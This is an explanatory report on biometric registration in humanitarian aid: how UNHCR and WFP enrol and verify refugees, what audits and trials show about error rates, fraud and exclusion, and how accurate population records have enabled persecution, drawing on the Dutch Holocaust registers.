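# Biometric registration in humanitarian aid: harm from the data itself, and lessons for AI assistants in crises

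## What aid agencies record and the terms used to describe it

Biometric registration in humanitarian aid means recording people's fingerprints, irises or faces, along with their names, family ties and other details, so that an aid agency can tell who has asked for help and who has received it. Two United Nations agencies are central to it. UNHCR, the refugee agency, protects refugees, helps them get documents and looks for lasting solutions, such as resettlement in another country. The World Food Programme (WFP) delivers food, or money to buy it.

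UNHCR and WFP both work on a very large scale. According to UNHCR's *Figures at a glance*, persecution, conflict and other violence had forced 118.2 million people from their homes by the end of June 2026, including 41.7 million refugees. According to WFP's *Annual Performance Report for 2025*, the agency assisted 120.9 million people in 80 countries that year, including about 12.5 million refugees. UNHCR has used biometrics since 2002. Ryo Inoue, writing on the agency's blog, describes equipment that captures up to ten fingerprints, two irises and a photograph of the face when a person first meets staff.

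### Why registration comes first

UNHCR's *Introduction to the Guidance on Registration and Identity management* defines registration as recording, verifying and updating information on individuals to protect, assist and document them. Many refugees arrive without papers because they lost them on the way or their state never issued any, and the agency's record then serves the purpose of a birth certificate or identity card. According to UNHCR's *Emergency Registration* (2026), registration gives people access to documents, assistance and services, and some safeguard against detention and refoulement, which is the forced return of a person to a place where they face danger.

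Aid usually follows the same order. *Janus* (2023), a paper on detecting duplicate aid recipients, divides the process into two phases, based largely on the process used by the International Committee of the Red Cross. In the registration phase, people go to a station, staff enrol those who are eligible, and each recipient gets an aid budget. In the distribution phase, recipients show proof of registration at a distribution centre and collect what their budget allows. UNHCR can organise a first distribution from little more than a count of families, but longer-term help depends on individual records.

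Cash aid has made it more important to identify recipients. WFP reached 38.7 million people through cash-based transfers in 2025, and a bank or mobile phone company that pays out money has to know whom it is paying. UNHCR cites financial rules on identity as one reason registration has become more urgent. Duplicate records also matter because a household registered twice can collect aid twice, leaving less for others.

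Donors add to the demand for individual records. UNHCR's *Registration tools* describes a shared platform on which aid organisations and donors track who has received what, and notes that several major donors require the organisations they fund to use it, even when the money does not pass through UNHCR.

The registration interview is often the only time an official meets every member of a family individually. Staff use it to find children travelling alone and people who cannot wash or dress without help, and refer them to specialists. Any criticism of what agencies record has to take this into account, because agencies use the same questions to collect data and to identify vulnerable people.

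### What a record contains

The length of a UNHCR record depends on how much time the staff have. UNHCR's *Define the data set* lists five standard sets of questions and estimates how long an interview with a family of five takes for each set.

| Data set | What staff record | Interview time |
|---|---|---|
| Group pre-registration | Size of the group, ages and sexes, special needs, and the name and country of origin of one contact person | 3 minutes |
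| Individual emergency registration | For each person: name, sex, date of birth, marital status, country of origin, place in the family and special needs, with a photograph and biometrics recommended | 15 minutes |
| Individual basic registration | Also parents' names, citizenship, religion, ethnicity, education and occupation | 25 minutes |
| Individual comprehensive registration | Also relatives, addresses in the countries of asylum and origin, identity documents, and reasons for being unable or unwilling to return | 50 minutes |
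| Individual enhanced registration | Also details for a particular purpose, such as resettlement | 60 to 90 minutes |

Biometrics take little extra time. Scanning the irises of all five people adds about four minutes, and irises plus fingerprints about ten.

Staff record religion and ethnicity at the basic level, well before any decision on a claim to refugee status. By the comprehensive level, the record covers a family network on both sides of a border. In its 2026 emergency guidance, UNHCR tells staff to collect only the minimum at first, but in its guidance on data sets it encourages offices to work towards the comprehensive set as their capacity grows. These can be stages of a single operation, but records then tend to get fuller the longer people stay.

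WFP's records are shorter. In a leaflet on SCOPE, its platform for managing recipients and payments, WFP (2019) lists name, age, gender, household size and location as typical contents and says the platform can also hold photographs, fingerprints and iris scans. SCOPE can exchange data with UNHCR systems, including proGres, which holds case records, and BIMS, which holds biometrics.

Identity data is any information that singles out a person or links them to a group, including names, numbers, biometrics, locations and combinations of details. A record without a name can still identify one woman if it gives her age, her village, the date she crossed the border and the number of her children. *Basic Principles of Data Protection*, a chapter of a handbook for humanitarian organisations, includes near the top of its checklist the question of whether the data is likely to identify individuals.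 Agency rules use the related term personal data, which UNHCR's *General Policy on Personal Data Protection and Privacy* (2022) defines as information relating to an identified or identifiable individual. The term identity data puts more emphasis on the group, because a column for ethnicity can endanger someone even when the reader of the record has no interest in that person as an individual.

### From a fingertip to a template

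A scanner captures an image of a fingerprint, iris or face. Software then extracts distinguishing features, such as the points where fingerprint ridges end or fork, and stores them as a numerical summary called a biometric template. *Introduction to Biometrics* (Hofstetter, Rajeshkumar and Kenney, 2024), a manual from the International Organization for Migration, explains that matching relies on these measurements and not on the original image. It should not be possible to rebuild the image from the template. The manual also notes that a match shows only that the finger on the scanner agrees with data already in the system, not that the name in the record is the person's legal name. Describing a match as proof of "identity" can obscure this limit.

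Two scans of the same finger are never identical, so a biometric system cannot check a template as simply right or wrong, as it would a password. The World Bank explains in a primer on biometrics that the system instead calculates a score for how likely it is that two samples belong together. The operator decides how high a score counts as a match. With a low threshold, the system will sometimes treat two people as one (a false match), and with a high threshold it will more often fail to recognise the same person (a false non-match). Error rates also depend heavily on the conditions in which images are captured. eu-LISA's *Biometric Technology* (2024), a brief from the European Union agency that runs large border and police databases, reports tests of the best face recognition algorithms in which the false non-match rate was 1 in 1,000 between two visa photographs and 1 in 20 between a visa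 photograph and a picture from a self-service kiosk. Conditions at a dusty registration site are likely to be closer to those at the kiosk.

People can't replace a fingerprint after a leak as they would a password. Using a different password for each account also limits a leak to one account, but a face or finger is the same in every system that has enrolled it, so whoever obtains the data can use it to trace the person from one system to another. Researchers are developing ways to derive several unrelated templates from a single finger, which would ease both problems, but in 2024 eu-LISA described this as a goal the field had not yet reached. Biometric data also remains usable for a long time. UNHCR sees no need to refresh an adult's data unless it becomes hard to match. It advises new scans for children every two or three years but still regards their older ones as valid for matching.

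### Deduplication and verification

Agencies use a template for two purposes. One is deduplication, or one-to-many matching, which compares a new person with everyone already enrolled to check whether they are already registered. Suppose a woman registers at one camp in March, loses her card, and arrives at another camp in June, where a clerk spells her name differently. The system compares her irises with all those on file and finds the March record, which the clerk reopens instead of creating a second one.

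Verification, or one-to-one matching, compares a person with one stored record to confirm a claimed identity. For example, a man collecting his family's rice hands over his card and puts a finger on a reader, which checks his fingerprint only against the template for that card.

Verification and deduplication need different kinds of storage. Verification can work from a template on a card that the man keeps in his pocket, with no central database. WFP's SCOPECARD, for example, is a smartcard that works offline and can carry biometrics. Deduplication needs a searchable store of everyone enrolled, because the woman in the example has lost her card, and a person who wanted to register twice would leave the first card at home. UNHCR has built a store that spans countries. Under its *Registration as an Identity Management Process*, staff should check new arrivals against existing records, whether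 from the same operation or elsewhere.

False matches are also more likely when a system searches a whole database than when it verifies one person's identity. Verification makes a single comparison, so if one in a million comparisons produces a false match, an impostor would succeed about once in a million attempts. At the same setting, a search through ten million records would produce about ten false matches for each newcomer. Combining prints from several fingers with scans of both irises greatly reduces that number, but someone still has to review the doubtful cases. UNHCR instructs its offices not to exclude anyone from help because of a biometric check alone.

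### Who controls the records, and under what rules

A holder is whoever controls a record at a given time, whether or not they collected it. The term is wider than "data controller" in privacy law, the party that decides why and how to process the data. In WFP's *Field Level Agreements Data Protection Conditions Frequently Asked Questions*, WFP is the controller, and the local organisations that register people on its behalf act on its instructions and must return or delete the data when their contract ends. "Holder" also covers a thief with a copy of the database, who would not normally be called a data controller.

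The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations and related agreements make the archives of UN agencies immune from national authorities. WFP applies this immunity to data about the people it assists, wherever the data is held, so no government may search or confiscate it, or see it without WFP's agreement. A partner organisation that receives an official demand for the data must tell WFP within 24 hours and hand over nothing until WFP authorises it in writing.

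The agencies follow data protection rules that they write themselves, in place of national law. UNHCR has its 2022 policy, and WFP's contract terms refer to a circular that its Executive Director issued in 2024. These rules include purpose limitation, which means that an organisation may not use data collected for one purpose for another, incompatible purpose. They also include data minimisation, which means collecting, keeping and sharing no more data than a stated purpose needs. The rules also refer to impact assessments, which are written analyses, made before processing starts, of the risks to the people whose data will be processed. UNHCR requires one where processing is likely to involve high risks to people's rights.

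These rules leave agencies considerable discretion. UNHCR's policy treats archiving, research, accountability and the long-term provision of protection and assistance as compatible with the original purpose, and the last of these could cover most of what a refugee agency does. Enforcement is internal. A refugee first complains to the UNHCR official responsible for the data. A committee with at least one outside member can then review the case and make a recommendation, but the High Commissioner, UNHCR's head, decides. Remedies include correcting or deleting the data and a written apology, but the policy rules out financial compensation. The immunity that protects the files from a hostile ministry also prevents courts from intervening on the refugee's behalf.

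Registering refugees is primarily the responsibility of states. In some countries UNHCR does it alone, while in others it works jointly with the government or each runs its own procedure. Over time, UNHCR often hands the task over to the government. UNHCR interviewers tell refugees that the agency may routinely share basic biographical data with the host government, which can fairly expect to know who is living in the country, but will share nothing with authorities in their country of origin without their consent. UNHCR also lets people refuse biometrics on legitimate personal grounds and still register, but where the government leads registration, this option may depend on government policy. Before signing a data-sharing agreement, UNHCR must assess how well the government would protect the data, for example through an impact assessment. UN immunity does not cover copies held in a ministry's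 own database.

The academic chapter *UNHCR and Biometrics* argues that the agency's use of biometrics parallels states' efforts to control migration far from their own borders. That is a contested way to describe a protection agency, but it draws attention to who else might want the records. The agencies have procedures for misread fingerprints and misspelled names. eu-LISA identifies a different risk, which it calls unintended use, in which a third party that obtains someone's biometric data may use it for purposes to which that person never agreed. The data itself can then harm the person, even when the scan is clear and the match is correct.

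## Deduplication and verification: what UNHCR and WFP use biometrics for

UNHCR first used biometrics in 2002, when it scanned the irises of Afghan refugees in Pakistan so that nobody could collect a one-off cash grant twice. Haberkorn reports on the agency's website that biometrics are now part of registration in more than 90 UNHCR country operations. WFP also uses biometrics to find duplicate records and to check who is collecting food or cash.

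### How UNHCR enrols a person

A clerk enters a person's biographical details in proGres, the registration and case management software that UNHCR first developed in 2003. The Biometric Identity Management System (BIMS), which UNHCR piloted in 2013 and has deployed since 2015, records the person's biometrics. Staff capture ten fingerprints, both irises and a photograph of the face from anyone aged five or over. The photograph is mainly for printing on identity documents.

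*Biometric Identity Management System* (2016), a presentation by Accenture, which worked on the software, describes the next steps. A server at the registration site converts the images into templates and searches its own database for a match. It then sends the enrolment to a central server, which searches the records of all the operations that use the system. If the central server finds a likely duplicate, it sends the case back to the site, where staff compare the two records and decide whether they belong to the same person, a step called adjudication.

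The equipment can also work without an internet connection. An offline site can search only the records it holds, so a person already registered in another country may have two records until the site reconnects.

A four-week pilot in Malawi showed that small children are hard to scan. Its 140 staff enrolled 16,849 refugees, taking an average of 2 minutes 11 seconds per person. Of those aged four or over, 87% gave more than four good fingerprints and 98% gave at least one good iris image. Staff could get no fingerprints from 96% of children under four, and no iris image from 86%. The system flagged 314 possible duplicates, and 91% of them involved children under four.

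When refugees collect aid, staff can use another UNHCR program, the Global Distribution Tool. It takes the list of eligible households from proGres, checks the collector's biometrics against BIMS and records what each household received. A household can name someone else to collect on its behalf.

UNHCR operations in the Middle East also use a separate system from IrisGuard, which UNHCR first adopted in Jordan for Syrian refugees. In camp supermarkets, a refugee looks into a scanner at the till, and the system confirms their identity and entitlement to aid without a card, voucher or PIN. Refugees can withdraw cash the same way from Cairo Amman Bank ATMs.

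### SCOPE and the exchange of data between agencies

WFP uses its SCOPE platform to track a household from registration to food collection. WFP's *Review of SCOPE In-Kind Rollout* (2025) describes the version for food distributions, which WFP developed in 2023. Staff or partner organisations register the household, and SCOPE calculates its ration from the number of members, the contents of the food basket and the number of days the food must last. WFP approves a distribution list only if there is enough food at the site. At the distribution, the collector presents a card with a QR code, a device scans it, and SCOPE marks the ration as distributed. WFP then compares the planned distribution with what people collected.

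This process can work without biometrics. WFP's full SCOPE card stores biometric data, while a cheaper "light" card carries only a QR code with household information. Anyone holding a light card can use it unless staff do another check.

UNHCR usually registers refugees and WFP usually feeds them, so the agencies have to share information. They agreed on rules for this in September 2018, in UNHCR's *Addendum on Data Sharing to the January 2011 Memorandum of Understanding* (2018). Gallinat and Mngodo, who work in communications for the two agencies, describe how the exchange works in two Tanzanian camps. Shortly before a distribution, WFP sends a request through PING, a UNHCR gateway for exchanging data with other organisations. UNHCR returns details such as names and addresses, and WFP loads them into SCOPE and onto handheld devices. After the distribution, WFP reports who came, which helps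 UNHCR keep its population figures up to date. The agencies can add biometric data to the transfer as a further check.

Agencies can also work with less data. WFP's (2025) audit of its operations in Ethiopia found that the office planned refugee rations from UNHCR's total numbers and verified individuals through UNHCR's systems at the distribution point, which does not require WFP to hold its own copy of the refugee register. The office was nevertheless finalising agreements to process refugee identities in bulk through SCOPE to get more detailed information.

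### How many people the systems cover

Accenture counted 385,000 people in BIMS in September 2015. Haberkorn, writing after UNHCR adopted its 2022 data protection policy, reported almost 12 million.

More recent figures cover registration with or without biometrics. UNHCR supported the individual registration of 1.9 million people in 2025, down from 2.7 million in 2024, according to *Access to territory, registration and documentation*, a chapter of its report on 2025. National authorities and UNHCR had individually registered 86% of refugees and asylum-seekers across 105 countries, compared with 91% a year earlier. Funding shortfalls had cut UNHCR's registration capacity by almost half, and the agency was less able to check that existing records were still accurate.

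By the end of June 2025, WFP had finished introducing SCOPE's food distribution functions only in Ethiopia and was still introducing them in 17 other countries. WFP's audit of its work in Chad found that 99% of the 3.2 million people it assisted there in 2025 had a SCOPE record (WFP, 2026). In Haiti, the system held records for about one million households (WFP, 2025). SCOPE records do not always include biometrics, and WFP's Haiti office collected none.

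### What small error rates mean for a million people

Deduplication compares each person's biometrics with everyone else's. For *n* people, that takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, or about 500 billion for a million people. If one comparison in a billion produces a false match, the system will wrongly link about 500 pairs of people. At one in a million, it will wrongly link about 500,000 pairs.

The number of comparisons grows with the square of the population. A database of 12 million people involves about 72 trillion pairs, so a false match rate of one in a billion would produce 72,000 wrong links. Each newcomer would have a 1.2% chance of matching a stranger. If 1.9 million people enrolled in a year, staff would have to resolve about 23,000 false alarms, or more than 60 a day. These rates are illustrations, not measurements of BIMS. Combining ten fingers with two irises should bring the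 rate far below one in a billion, although records with few good images lose much of that advantage.

Adjudicators have to separate false matches from real duplicates. If they wrongly decide that two people are the same, they may close a genuine refugee's record. The system can also miss a duplicate, which leaves one person with two records.

At verification, the more common danger is a false non-match, where the system fails to recognise a registered person. If a million people each scan a finger to collect their food and 1% get a false non-match, the system rejects 10,000 people at every distribution. If one person collects for each family of five, the system rejects only 2,000 people, but each rejection affects the whole family, so 10,000 people may still go without food.

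If one million people are scanned at each of 12 monthly distributions, a 1% error rate produces 120,000 failed scans. If the failures fell at random, about 114,000 people would fail at least once in the year. If they always fell on people with worn fingertips, the same 10,000 people would fail every month. The average error rate is the same in both cases, although the second is much worse for the people affected.

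A failed scan is also weak evidence of fraud when fraud is rare. Suppose that 1,000 of the million collectors are impostors and the system catches all of them. It also rejects 1% of the 999,000 genuine recipients, which is 9,990 people. About 91% of the people it rejects are entitled to their food. This is a good reason for UNHCR's rule against excluding anyone because of a biometric check alone. How many people go without food depends on what staff do after a scan fails. If a photograph or a short interview resolves 95% of the wrongful rejections, about 500 genuine recipients still leave without food.

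### The case for collecting biometrics

Biometrics can give people without papers a lasting link to their own record, as UNHCR argued when it introduced BIMS. In SecureIDNews' *UN biometric system streamlines relief to refugees*, UNHCR official Jefferies said the agency wanted to be sure of refugees' identity from its first meeting with them onwards. With a central database, they would not need a card to prove who they were. Olivier Mzaliwa, a Congolese refugee who enrolled during the Malawi pilot, told UNHCR, "I can be someone now." His registration meant that the agency would always know who he was.

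This argument is strongest for people who move. If a woman loses her card but stays in the same camp, neighbours and a photograph may be enough to reconnect her with her record. They are much less useful if she arrives alone in another country. But much of what she gains comes from registration itself, which gives her a document and a recognised status that biometrics help her recover.

Biometrics also help agencies find duplicate records, which do more harm as budgets shrink because they leave less aid for other families. According to UNHCR's *Global Report 2025* (2026), the agency's available funds fell by $1.246 billion in 2025, to $3.932 billion, enough to cover 37% of its needs. By January 2026 it had cut more than a third of its workforce. Donors had placed tight conditions on 44% of its funding, up from 24% a year earlier. Biometric records could protect the budget as well as the fairness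 of each distribution if donors see them as evidence that aid reaches the right people.

All three arguments depend on how much biometrics add to measures an agency could take without them, such as recounting people, checking photographs or changing who hands out the food. Most programmes introduce several of these measures at once.

### Uganda's recount and Kenya's savings

Uganda carried out one of the largest tests. The government and UNHCR recounted the country's refugees between March and October 2018, after concerns about inflated figures and allegations of corruption. UNHCR (2018) reported that more than 400 staff at over 68 sites asked refugees to appear in person and enrolled them in the biometric system. According to the preliminary result in a joint statement by the government and UNHCR (2018), staff verified 1,092,213 of 1,444,856 registered people, a gap of 352,643.

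| Reason a registered person was missing from the recount | People | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives did not know where the person was | 158,533 | 45.0% |
| Relatives reported a return to the country of origin | 34,174 | 9.7% |
| The person had registered more than once | 9,481 | 2.7% |
| Relatives reported a death | 3,931 | 1.1% |
| The person was a Ugandan national | 1,489 | 0.4% |
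| Other closed records, probably linked to a separate count of urban refugees | 47,882 | 13.6% |
| No explanation | 97,153 | 27.5% |

Most of the reduction came from asking people to appear in person. Biometrics clearly identified the 9,481 duplicates. Staff also turned away about 35,000 people early in the exercise because they had already verified elsewhere or were impersonating someone. If no other check would have caught either group, biometrics kept about 44,000 extra people out of the total, roughly an eighth of the reduction. In that case, the number of refugees would still have fallen by about 21% without biometrics, instead of 24%.

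That calculation may underestimate how much biometrics contributed. Some people with several cards may have stayed away because they expected a scan to expose them, and they would then be counted among the missing. A recount without biometrics would also have been easier to cheat, since teams were working in several settlements at once. Biometrics therefore made the new total more credible, even if they accounted for only a small part of the reduction.

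UNHCR reported that 40% of the people whom relatives had reported absent were between 3 and 12 years old. Staff did not fingerprint children under five, so families may have registered the same child repeatedly to receive more aid. A fingerprint system could not have prevented this, but the recount exposed it by requiring families to bring the child.

Results also varied widely between settlements in the same exercise. Daily Monitor's *We found inflated refugee numbers but we know why*, an article by two Ugandan ministers and a UNHCR representative, reported that refugee numbers fell by 9% in Nakivale and 58% in Imvepi. Refugees from South Sudan had arrived in the region around Imvepi so quickly that registration staff could not keep up. The quality of the original registration probably explains much of the difference.

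The officials' explanations for the missing people also changed. During the exercise, the ministers and the UNHCR representative wrote that they had no evidence of large-scale returns to South Sudan, where the situation was still tense. The later joint statement suggested that about 80,000 people might have gone back. Some of the missing were probably real refugees who had moved within Uganda. The law lets refugees live where they choose, and those in towns received no aid that would have encouraged them to attend. The government gave people who had missed the exercise two months to come forward. The preliminary figures do not show how many of the missing were genuine refugees who lost their registration and how many had left or never existed.

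In October 2013, WFP and UNHCR began checking the fingerprints of everyone who came to collect food in Kenya's Dadaab and Kakuma camps. A person whose prints did not match could still receive food if staff could confirm their identity from a photograph or a short interview. WFP reported savings of $1.5 million a month, or $18 million a year at that rate.

Before the project, WFP had no effective way to confirm that the people collecting food were refugees living in the camps and entitled to rations, so almost any reliable check would have saved money. The total saved could include rations for people who had left the camps, food that others had collected with their cards, and rations that genuine refugees lost because they failed the check. To isolate the effect of biometrics, WFP would have needed to compare distribution points that used fingerprints with similar ones that used photographs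 and an up-to-date list.

UNHCR describes how iris scans in Jordan confirm a refugee's identity and entitlement at the till. Its guidance gives no figures for fraud before and after the scans were introduced, so it doesn't show how much, if anything, they saved.

### What WFP's auditors found in Ethiopia, Chad and Haiti

In June 2023, WFP suspended general food aid across Ethiopia after allegations that people were diverting it. Until then, its Ethiopia office had delivered food to local authorities based on total numbers and knew little about who received it. WFP then took over the recipient lists, replaced local authorities with non-governmental organisations at the distribution points, increased monitoring and introduced digital registration. The office estimated the extra cost at 88.9 million dollars, 71% of it for the recurring expense of working through these organisations.

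Biometrics were one part of this overhaul and were only partly in place by May 2025. WFP had enrolled 671,000 people biometrically. Auditors found 33,391 suspected duplicate biometric records, equal to about 5% of that number, which staff were still reviewing. Only 943 of them appeared in transactions where someone had collected food. Auditors also found 508 possible cases of double collection, or 0.03% of transactions. The office had not begun to verify people biometrically at collection because it was still buying the devices, so these checks cannot explain any improvement up to then.

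The duplicates that people used were therefore few, although this does not show how many there would have been without enrolment. Even a perfect fingerprint check would not have fixed other weaknesses. Some users of SCOPE could both reactivate a household's record and approve the reactivation, so a dishonest employee could restore a household that no longer qualified. People also continued to sell part of their food after collecting it, mainly to pay for soap, milling, transport and other needs. WFP's investigators had found no evidence of a large-scale scheme by its employees or partners to divert food before distribution.

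In Chad in 2025, WFP checked refugees' biometrics, along with their refugee and ration cards, before assisting them. It did not require a PIN or biometrics from residents of the surrounding communities who received short-term help. Residents made up half of the 3.2 million people assisted. WFP's Chad office said that many residents could not read well enough to use a PIN securely, national identity cards were unreliable, biometrics were expensive, and staff wanted to use less invasive methods for short programmes.

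Auditors considered this a fraud risk and also found problems with the cards. Staff activated light cards when they gave them to partner organisations, before the intended recipients had them. The tracking system listed 184,000 cards as printed but undistributed, although some may have been distributed without being recorded. The auditors asked for better control of the cards, and for stronger checks at distribution sites where neither a PIN nor biometrics was feasible. They assessed the risk of fraud among residents, not the amount, so their report cannot show whether the refugees' biometric checks prevented more losses than they cost.

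In Haiti, WFP found more than 17,000 duplicates among about a million registered households, or roughly 2%. People could register with several different identity documents, and staff had no single number or biometric to link the records. The true share is probably higher, because a search of names and documents will miss someone who uses different ones each time. The difference between Ethiopia's 5% and Haiti's 2% therefore does not show that duplication is less common without biometrics.

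Many of Haiti's problems had simpler causes. Only 25% of beneficiary data met the auditors' standard, because partners often registered the head of household and an alternate and entered placeholders for everyone else. The office had imported old spreadsheets into SCOPE without checking them, and some of the records were of people it had last helped in 2014. At distributions, staff did not always check identity cards, and community leaders sometimes vouched for people who had none. Better lists and consistent card checks would address much of this. The office attributed the limited registration to insecurity, urgency and cost, which would also make it hard to collect biometrics from a million households.

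WFP's Haiti office was considering biometric registration but had not carried out a countrywide privacy impact assessment of the options. It was already hosting the Haitian government's social registry, which covered more than 500,000 households, on a WFP cloud server, and it had not fully acted on the recommendations of a 2021 privacy assessment. Auditors asked the office to assess privacy risks and compare the costs and benefits of biometrics with other options before deciding.

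### Whether donors respond

Donor confidence is the hardest benefit to measure. In Ethiopia, donors praised the reforms after 2023, but they were responding to the whole programme, including its new distribution partners and closer monitoring. WFP's office there still faced a shortfall of $187 million for the six months from August 2025. Donors in Haiti also told auditors they were satisfied with WFP's leadership and efficiency, although the Haiti office collected no biometrics.

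Uganda's recount did not bring an immediate increase in funding. The *NGO joint statement Verification exercise confirms Uganda hosts Africas largest refugee population* (2018), signed by organisations such as Oxfam and the Norwegian Refugee Council, reported late that year that donors had provided only 42% of the year's requirement. But donors might have given even less if they had continued to doubt the refugee numbers. Agencies may need credible lists to keep the support they have, but the available evidence does not show that biometrics attract new money, or that donors would reject a well-run list without them.

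### Randomised evidence from India

The best measurements of biometric payments come from India, where recipients are mostly citizens, the government runs the programmes, and people can vote or go to court over lost benefits. These results cannot give a direct estimate for a refugee camp, but they allow a comparison between similar places with and without biometric systems.

In *Building State Capacity* (2016), Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied biometric smartcards used to pay public work scheme wages and social security pensions in Andhra Pradesh. The state introduced the cards in a random order across 157 subdistricts with 19 million people. Payments in the work scheme became faster and more predictable. Less money went missing in both programmes, and the researchers found no loss of access. Besides introducing biometrics, the reform changed who delivered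 the payments, and the government continued to pay people who had not enrolled.

The same researchers found a less favourable result in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), a study of subsidised food in the state of Jharkhand. A randomly assigned requirement for biometric authentication before people could collect their rations did not reduce losses on its own. It also cut benefits by about 10% for the roughly 20% of recipients who had not previously registered an ID. The state later used the authentication records to calculate how much grain shops should still have. This reduced losses substantially, but genuine recipients also received less.

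The two studies show that a biometric system can reduce theft in one programme and mainly burden recipients in another. They do not prove that Andhra Pradesh avoided exclusion because it kept paying people without cards, since the studies differ in more than their rules for people who could not authenticate. Aid agencies need to measure losses among genuine recipients alongside fraud, because a fall in the amount of food distributed looks the same in the accounts whether the missing claimant was an impostor or a genuine recipient with worn fingertips.

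### Who goes without

The published results from Kenya, Uganda and Ethiopia cover savings, missing people or duplicates, but none includes a reliable count of eligible people who lost aid because of a biometric error. UNHCR's safeguards should reduce such losses, and in Ethiopia WFP staff extended distribution periods so that people would not lose their food because of delays. People can also be excluded before any scan if they decline to enrol, as some Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh did.

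An agency could measure the problem by recording every failed scan, the result of the second check and whether the person eventually received food. It could then identify people whose scans fail repeatedly and compare results by age and occupation. People who leave without food also need a working way to complain. In Chad, about 37% of complaints to WFP in 2025 came through its call centre, but the hotline was out of service when auditors tested it three times in February 2026.

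## Harm from the data itself: the definition and the argument

Harm from the data itself is harm caused by a record that works as designed but is held by someone, or used for something, the person did not expect. It requires no error, unlike the harm to a refugee who goes without food after a failed scan.

Suppose a woman flees across a border and registers at a camp. If a clerk merges her record with a stranger's and she loses her ration, she suffers harm from error. If staff make her uncover her hair in front of men, or threaten her family with hunger unless she gives her fingerprints, the harm comes from the act of collection, and she would suffer it even if the agency deleted her record that evening. If an employee looks up her shelter number and demands money from her, he has misused the data, and the agency can dismiss him and tighten access. Now suppose none of this happens, but six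 years later the ministry whose soldiers burned her village obtains the file and finds the name and address of a brother who stayed behind. The agency may have followed all its rules, and the entry is dangerous because it is accurate.

Misuse is hard to distinguish from harm from the data itself when an organisation officially uses its own records for a new purpose. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on AI and authoritarian rule, describes Sfera, a system the Moscow authorities introduced to speed up metro payments. It cites reports up to 2022 that the authorities identified 141 residents through Sfera and detained them over protests. The same authorities held the data throughout, but passengers paying a fare had no reason to expect this use. Rules on staff conduct do not protect people in such cases, because the institution itself has chosen the new use.

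People whose data is on file are at risk long before anyone harms them, and the law handles that period badly. *Privacy Harms* (Citron and Solove, 2022) explains that US courts often dismiss privacy claims because they see no harm they can recognise. *Risk and Anxiety*, by the same two law professors, covers stolen data, where the dispute is over whether a greater chance of future fraud already counts as an injury. For refugees, this report uses "harm" only for what a later holder or use of the data does to them, and treats everything before that as risk.

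### The argument in five steps

The case that collection itself creates a risk has five premises:

1. The record ties a person whom someone could find to an attribute that could endanger them.
2. The record outlasts the conditions in which the agency collected it.
3. Its holder or its use can change through sharing, capture, theft, compulsion or reuse.
4. Some later holder has a motive to harm the people in it.
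5. Those people cannot withdraw it.

If all five hold, later safeguards may reduce the risk but cannot remove it.

A label alone is rarely enough to find a person. *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van Joden* (Tammes, 2009), a study of how far the registration of Jews contributed to their murder in the Second World War, distinguishes between being visible in a card index and being findable. When the SS officer Theodor Dannecker organised the arrest of Rome's Jews in October 1943, he had a membership list, a list from the Interior Ministry and a map, but rumours had circulated for days and many of the people on his lists had left or gone into hiding. In an aid record, the ethnicity column makes a person visible, while the address, photograph and relatives' names help someone find them.

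Agencies cannot always tell in advance which attribute will put people in danger. In *The Dark Side of Numbers*, a survey of how governments have used population data in human rights abuses, Seltzer and Anderson (2001) note that persecutors usually select victims by race, religion, birthplace or language, but have also targeted city dwellers and people with advanced education. UNHCR's basic data set includes both education and occupation. Data without names can also be dangerous. In 1942 the US Census Bureau gave the army maps showing how many Japanese Americans lived on each city block, which helped the army plan to intern them.

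Rwanda shows how long a recorded category can last and how its use can change. In the 1930s, Belgian administrators used a population register to fix who was Hutu and who was Tutsi, as part of a policy that favoured the Tutsi. The register survived Belgium's shift to supporting the Hutu in 1959 and independence in 1962. In 1994 the organisers of the genocide used it to plan the killing of Tutsi.

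Records can pass to a new holder without a break-in. Of Dannecker's two lists in Rome, the membership list was stolen, but the ministry handed over the other. Legal promises can also lapse, as when the US Congress set aside the confidentiality of census data in both world wars. More recently, Myanmar received lists of Rohingya refugees, Afghan payroll databases remained after the government that built them fell, and WFP's registration application in Gaza was breached in 2026.

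For ordinary records, the premise most likely to fail is that someone wants to harm the people listed, since few people would want to persecute a supermarket's customers. But many refugees have fled a government or armed group that already wanted to hurt them, so a possible persecutor exists when they register. The officials who supply the data need not share that motive. Seltzer and Anderson compared census and registration officials who helped with wartime persecution or offered to, and found that career opportunism and professional zeal mattered more than ideology or fear, though they caution that their cases may not be typical.

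Even a government can find it hard to withdraw data once it has been collected. In 1946 the Dutch authorities told municipalities to send in every population card marked "J" for Jew so that the cards could be destroyed, but many municipalities had kept copies of the lists they had made for the German police. Decades later, Croes and Tammes used those copies to work out who had survived in 306 municipalities, as Croes describes in *The Holocaust in the Netherlands and the Rate of Jewish Survival* (2006). A refugee who asks an agency to erase her file has no way to check whether copies of it remain.

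The premises establish that a risk exists while any copy survives, but not how large it is. Deleting every copy ends the risk of future transfers but cannot undo one that has already happened. This is why Seltzer and Anderson call it the "ultimate safeguard" not to gather or save data that links individuals to a vulnerable group. The Netherlands adopted that safeguard shortly after the war by removing religion from its census and population register.

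### The test of the Dutch registers

By 1938 Dutch municipalities were keeping a card for each resident, which a senior statistician said would follow people "from cradle to grave". After invading in 1940, the German occupiers planned to compile a list of Jews from these cards. Jacob Lentz, who headed the national inspectorate of population registers, pointed out that the cards recorded only membership of a Jewish congregation and that tracing everyone's grandparents would take years. In January 1941 the occupiers instead ordered everyone with at least one Jewish grandparent to register with their mayor. About 160,000 people did so, and the occupiers classed 140,001 of them as full Jews. Very few people refused to register, partly because they assumed that officials, congregations and neighbours already knew.

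Clerks then used the new declarations to mark the cards of Jews in the old population register with a "J", and clipped a tab to the top of each so that they could find it quickly. Municipalities already tracked every change of address, and in June 1942 the authorities told most of them to send five copies of an alphabetical list of Jewish residents, with current addresses, to the office in charge of deportation by 15 July. Transports to the death camps began that month. Most Jews received a summons by post or were at home when police came for them.

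In the Netherlands, 27% of Jews survived the Holocaust, compared with 60% in Belgium and 75% in France. The historian Hans Blom attributed the low Dutch rate mainly to an efficient bureaucracy with nearly complete registration and hard-to-forge identity cards. Seltzer and Anderson add that Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews. They think the best explanation is that the refugees avoided registering. Responsible Data's *Dangerous Data*, a popular account of data in genocides, suggests that the Dutch death rate may be evidence of how effective the registers were.

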